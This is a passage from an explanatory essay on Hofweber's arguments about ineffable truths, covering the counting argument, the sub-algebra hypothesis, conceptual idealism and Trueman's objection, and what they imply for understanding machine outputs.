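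Those who expect another gap accept that a person could write down any message, but doubt that this is enough for someone to understand it. Suppose an idea takes 100,000 pages to explain, each page makes sense only to a reader who has most of the others in mind, and no shorter version exists. Even with every page on paper, the reader would still have to combine them mentally. Someone could also carry out a program by hand for centuries and get the right answer without knowing why it was right.

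These intuitions are largely compatible, because the first is mainly about conveying the statement and the procedure, while the second is about understanding. By Hofweber's definition, the idea in the 100,000 pages is not completely ineffable, since unlimited memory would solve the problem. But someone who could hold 100,000 pages in mind at once would be very unlike any human being. Hofweber's definition suits his question about the nature of reality, but it leaves out the limits of human memory, which probably matter most for reading a machine's results.

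### More numbers than sentences

The counting argument is meant to prove that there are ineffable truths, and it doesn't require imagining superior beings. Every sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could put all possible sentences in a numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically.

No numbered list can include all the real numbers, which are the numbers whose decimal expansions may go on for ever. Suppose a list of those between 0 and 1 begins with 0.518…, 0.203… and 0.774…. The first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third are 5, 0 and 4. Changing each of these digits, for example to 6, 1 and 5, and continuing in the same way down the list gives a new number, 0.615…. It differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit and so on, so it can't be anywhere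 on the list.

For each real number, there is a separate fact that it is a real number. There are more of these facts than there are sentences, so most of them seem to have no sentence of their own. People can use one sentence to state different facts in different situations, as with "I'll have another one of those", but Hofweber doubts that this helps much, since nobody can point at a real number.

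He himself answers that these facts differ only in which number they are about. "It is a real number" would state any of them if the speaker could refer to the number, just as people today can refer to Socrates because others passed on his name. He thinks the interesting question is whether anything would remain ineffable if people could refer to every object, and the counting argument doesn't address it.

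The argument is even weaker when applied to machines. Everything a digital computer stores or prints is a finite string, which a person with enough time could copy out. All possible computer outputs would fit in a numbered list, just as all sentences do. A computer can work with a number such as pi because a short program generates its digits, but no computer can single out a number that has no finite description. So if some truths can't be stated because there are too few sentences, a computer can't output them either.

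Mathematicians can also cover an infinite collection of cases in a single sentence. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about infinitely many zeros.

However, a person could copy a machine's string of symbols exactly and still be unable to say what it means, because the string might express something that human thought cannot represent.

### Why people might never notice

Hofweber thinks that if there are ineffable truths, the most likely obstacle is a structure that human language lacks. In a language where every sentence says that some object has some property, such as "the lamp is on" or "the switch is up", speakers couldn't say that the lamp is on because the switch is up, even if they had more names for objects. English has the word "because", but it could lack ways to express other connections of this kind that nobody has thought of.

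If some truths can't be stated in any human language, why do scientists never seem to run into something they can't describe? Hofweber explains this by analogy with the whole numbers, including negative ones. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two of them always gives another whole number. Someone who knew only these numbers and operations would never come across ½ and might conclude that there was nothing between 0 and 1. Similarly, the causes and explanations of things we can describe may nearly always be things we can describe too, so we wouldn't come across the rest. He calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis.

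If the hypothesis is correct, ineffable truths hardly affect ordinary questions. Anyone who can ask why the sky is blue can also state the answer, even if they never find it. But claims about reality as a whole, such as the claim that everything is physical, may only reflect what people are able to think about, so Hofweber recommends modesty about them.

This would be good news for people trying to read machine results. Mathematicians, doctors and lenders ask their questions in human language, so the answers and the reasons for them could nearly always be stated in principle, though perhaps at great length. But the hypothesis is only a proposed explanation of why people have never encountered anything ineffable. McGinn would say that consciousness is a counterexample, because people can describe it but may never be able to explain it.

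### What "every fact" means

Hofweber makes the case for ineffable truths, then argues that it rests on an assumption about language that is probably false. Most philosophers think that in "Simon believes that grass is blue", the words "that grass is blue" name a thing called a proposition, much as "Simon" names a person. On this view, facts and propositions exist independently of us, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if human minds could represent all of them.

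Hofweber thinks that such a clause specifies what Simon believes without naming anything, so he has to explain why it follows that Simon believes something. He compares this with a girl who wants a unicorn. It follows that she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. He suggests that "She wants something" works like a very long "or" sentence: she wants a unicorn, or a pony, or a bicycle, and so on through every way of completing the sentence in the speaker's language. A sentence with "everything" works like a very long "and" sentence.

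On Hofweber's account, the claim that people can state every fact amounts to "people can state that grass is green, and people can state that snow is white, and …". Each part is true because anyone who says the words after "that" states the fact. In his full version, the sentences can also refer to any object, which is how he deals with the real numbers. On this account, no fact is ineffable for us. The superior beings might have better technology, but they couldn't represent any fact that we can't.

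This looks like a trick, since a person could equally claim to own everything by using "everything" to mean only her own belongings. Hofweber replies that she is ignoring other people's belongings, which exist, whereas he isn't leaving out any facts, because facts aren't things that exist separately from our talk of them. He calls this view conceptual idealism and develops it in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023). It implies that the range of possible facts is tied to what people can think, but not that minds create electrons or decide which claims are true.

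He admits that the paper doesn't settle whether clauses such as "that grass is blue" name things, which is largely an empirical question about how people use language. He has defended his answer elsewhere and therefore sides with the view that nothing is ineffable.

### Physicists in the year 3000

Trueman (2020), in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, agrees with Hofweber that these clauses don't name anything but denies that Hofweber's conclusion follows. "Simon believes something" could instead mean that there is a way for the world to be and Simon believes that the world is that way. This reading doesn't treat ways for the world to be as objects or limit them to those that English sentences can already describe. So there could be a way for the world to be that humans can't represent.

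Hofweber has objected to this reading elsewhere. "Something is annoying Simon" seems to follow both from "Daniel is annoying Simon" and from "that he hasn't eaten yet is annoying Simon". If Trueman is right, "something" would need a different meaning in each case, one for people and other objects and one for ways for the world to be. Trueman replies that Hofweber has a similar problem, since "is annoying Simon" can't function the same way in both sentences if "Daniel" names something and "that he hasn't eaten yet" doesn't.

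Trueman's main objection is that Hofweber's reasoning would also show that present-day English can express every fact, including any that physicists will discover in the next thousand years. But suppose we overheard a conversation between physicists of the 31st century. We might be able to translate their remarks about the weather but not the technical parts. If they waited for evidence before asserting the untranslatable sentences, and combined them with ordinary ones in their reasoning, we would have good reason to think those sentences meant something. Giving English a name for every object wouldn't help, because we would still lack the concepts.

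The example also weakens Davidson's argument, because the parts we could translate would give us reason to think that the rest was meaningful. It does not show that there are truths people could never think, since the future physicists are people and could presumably teach us their concepts. If they were machines, we could no longer assume this, and we could only find out whether we could learn their concepts by trying.
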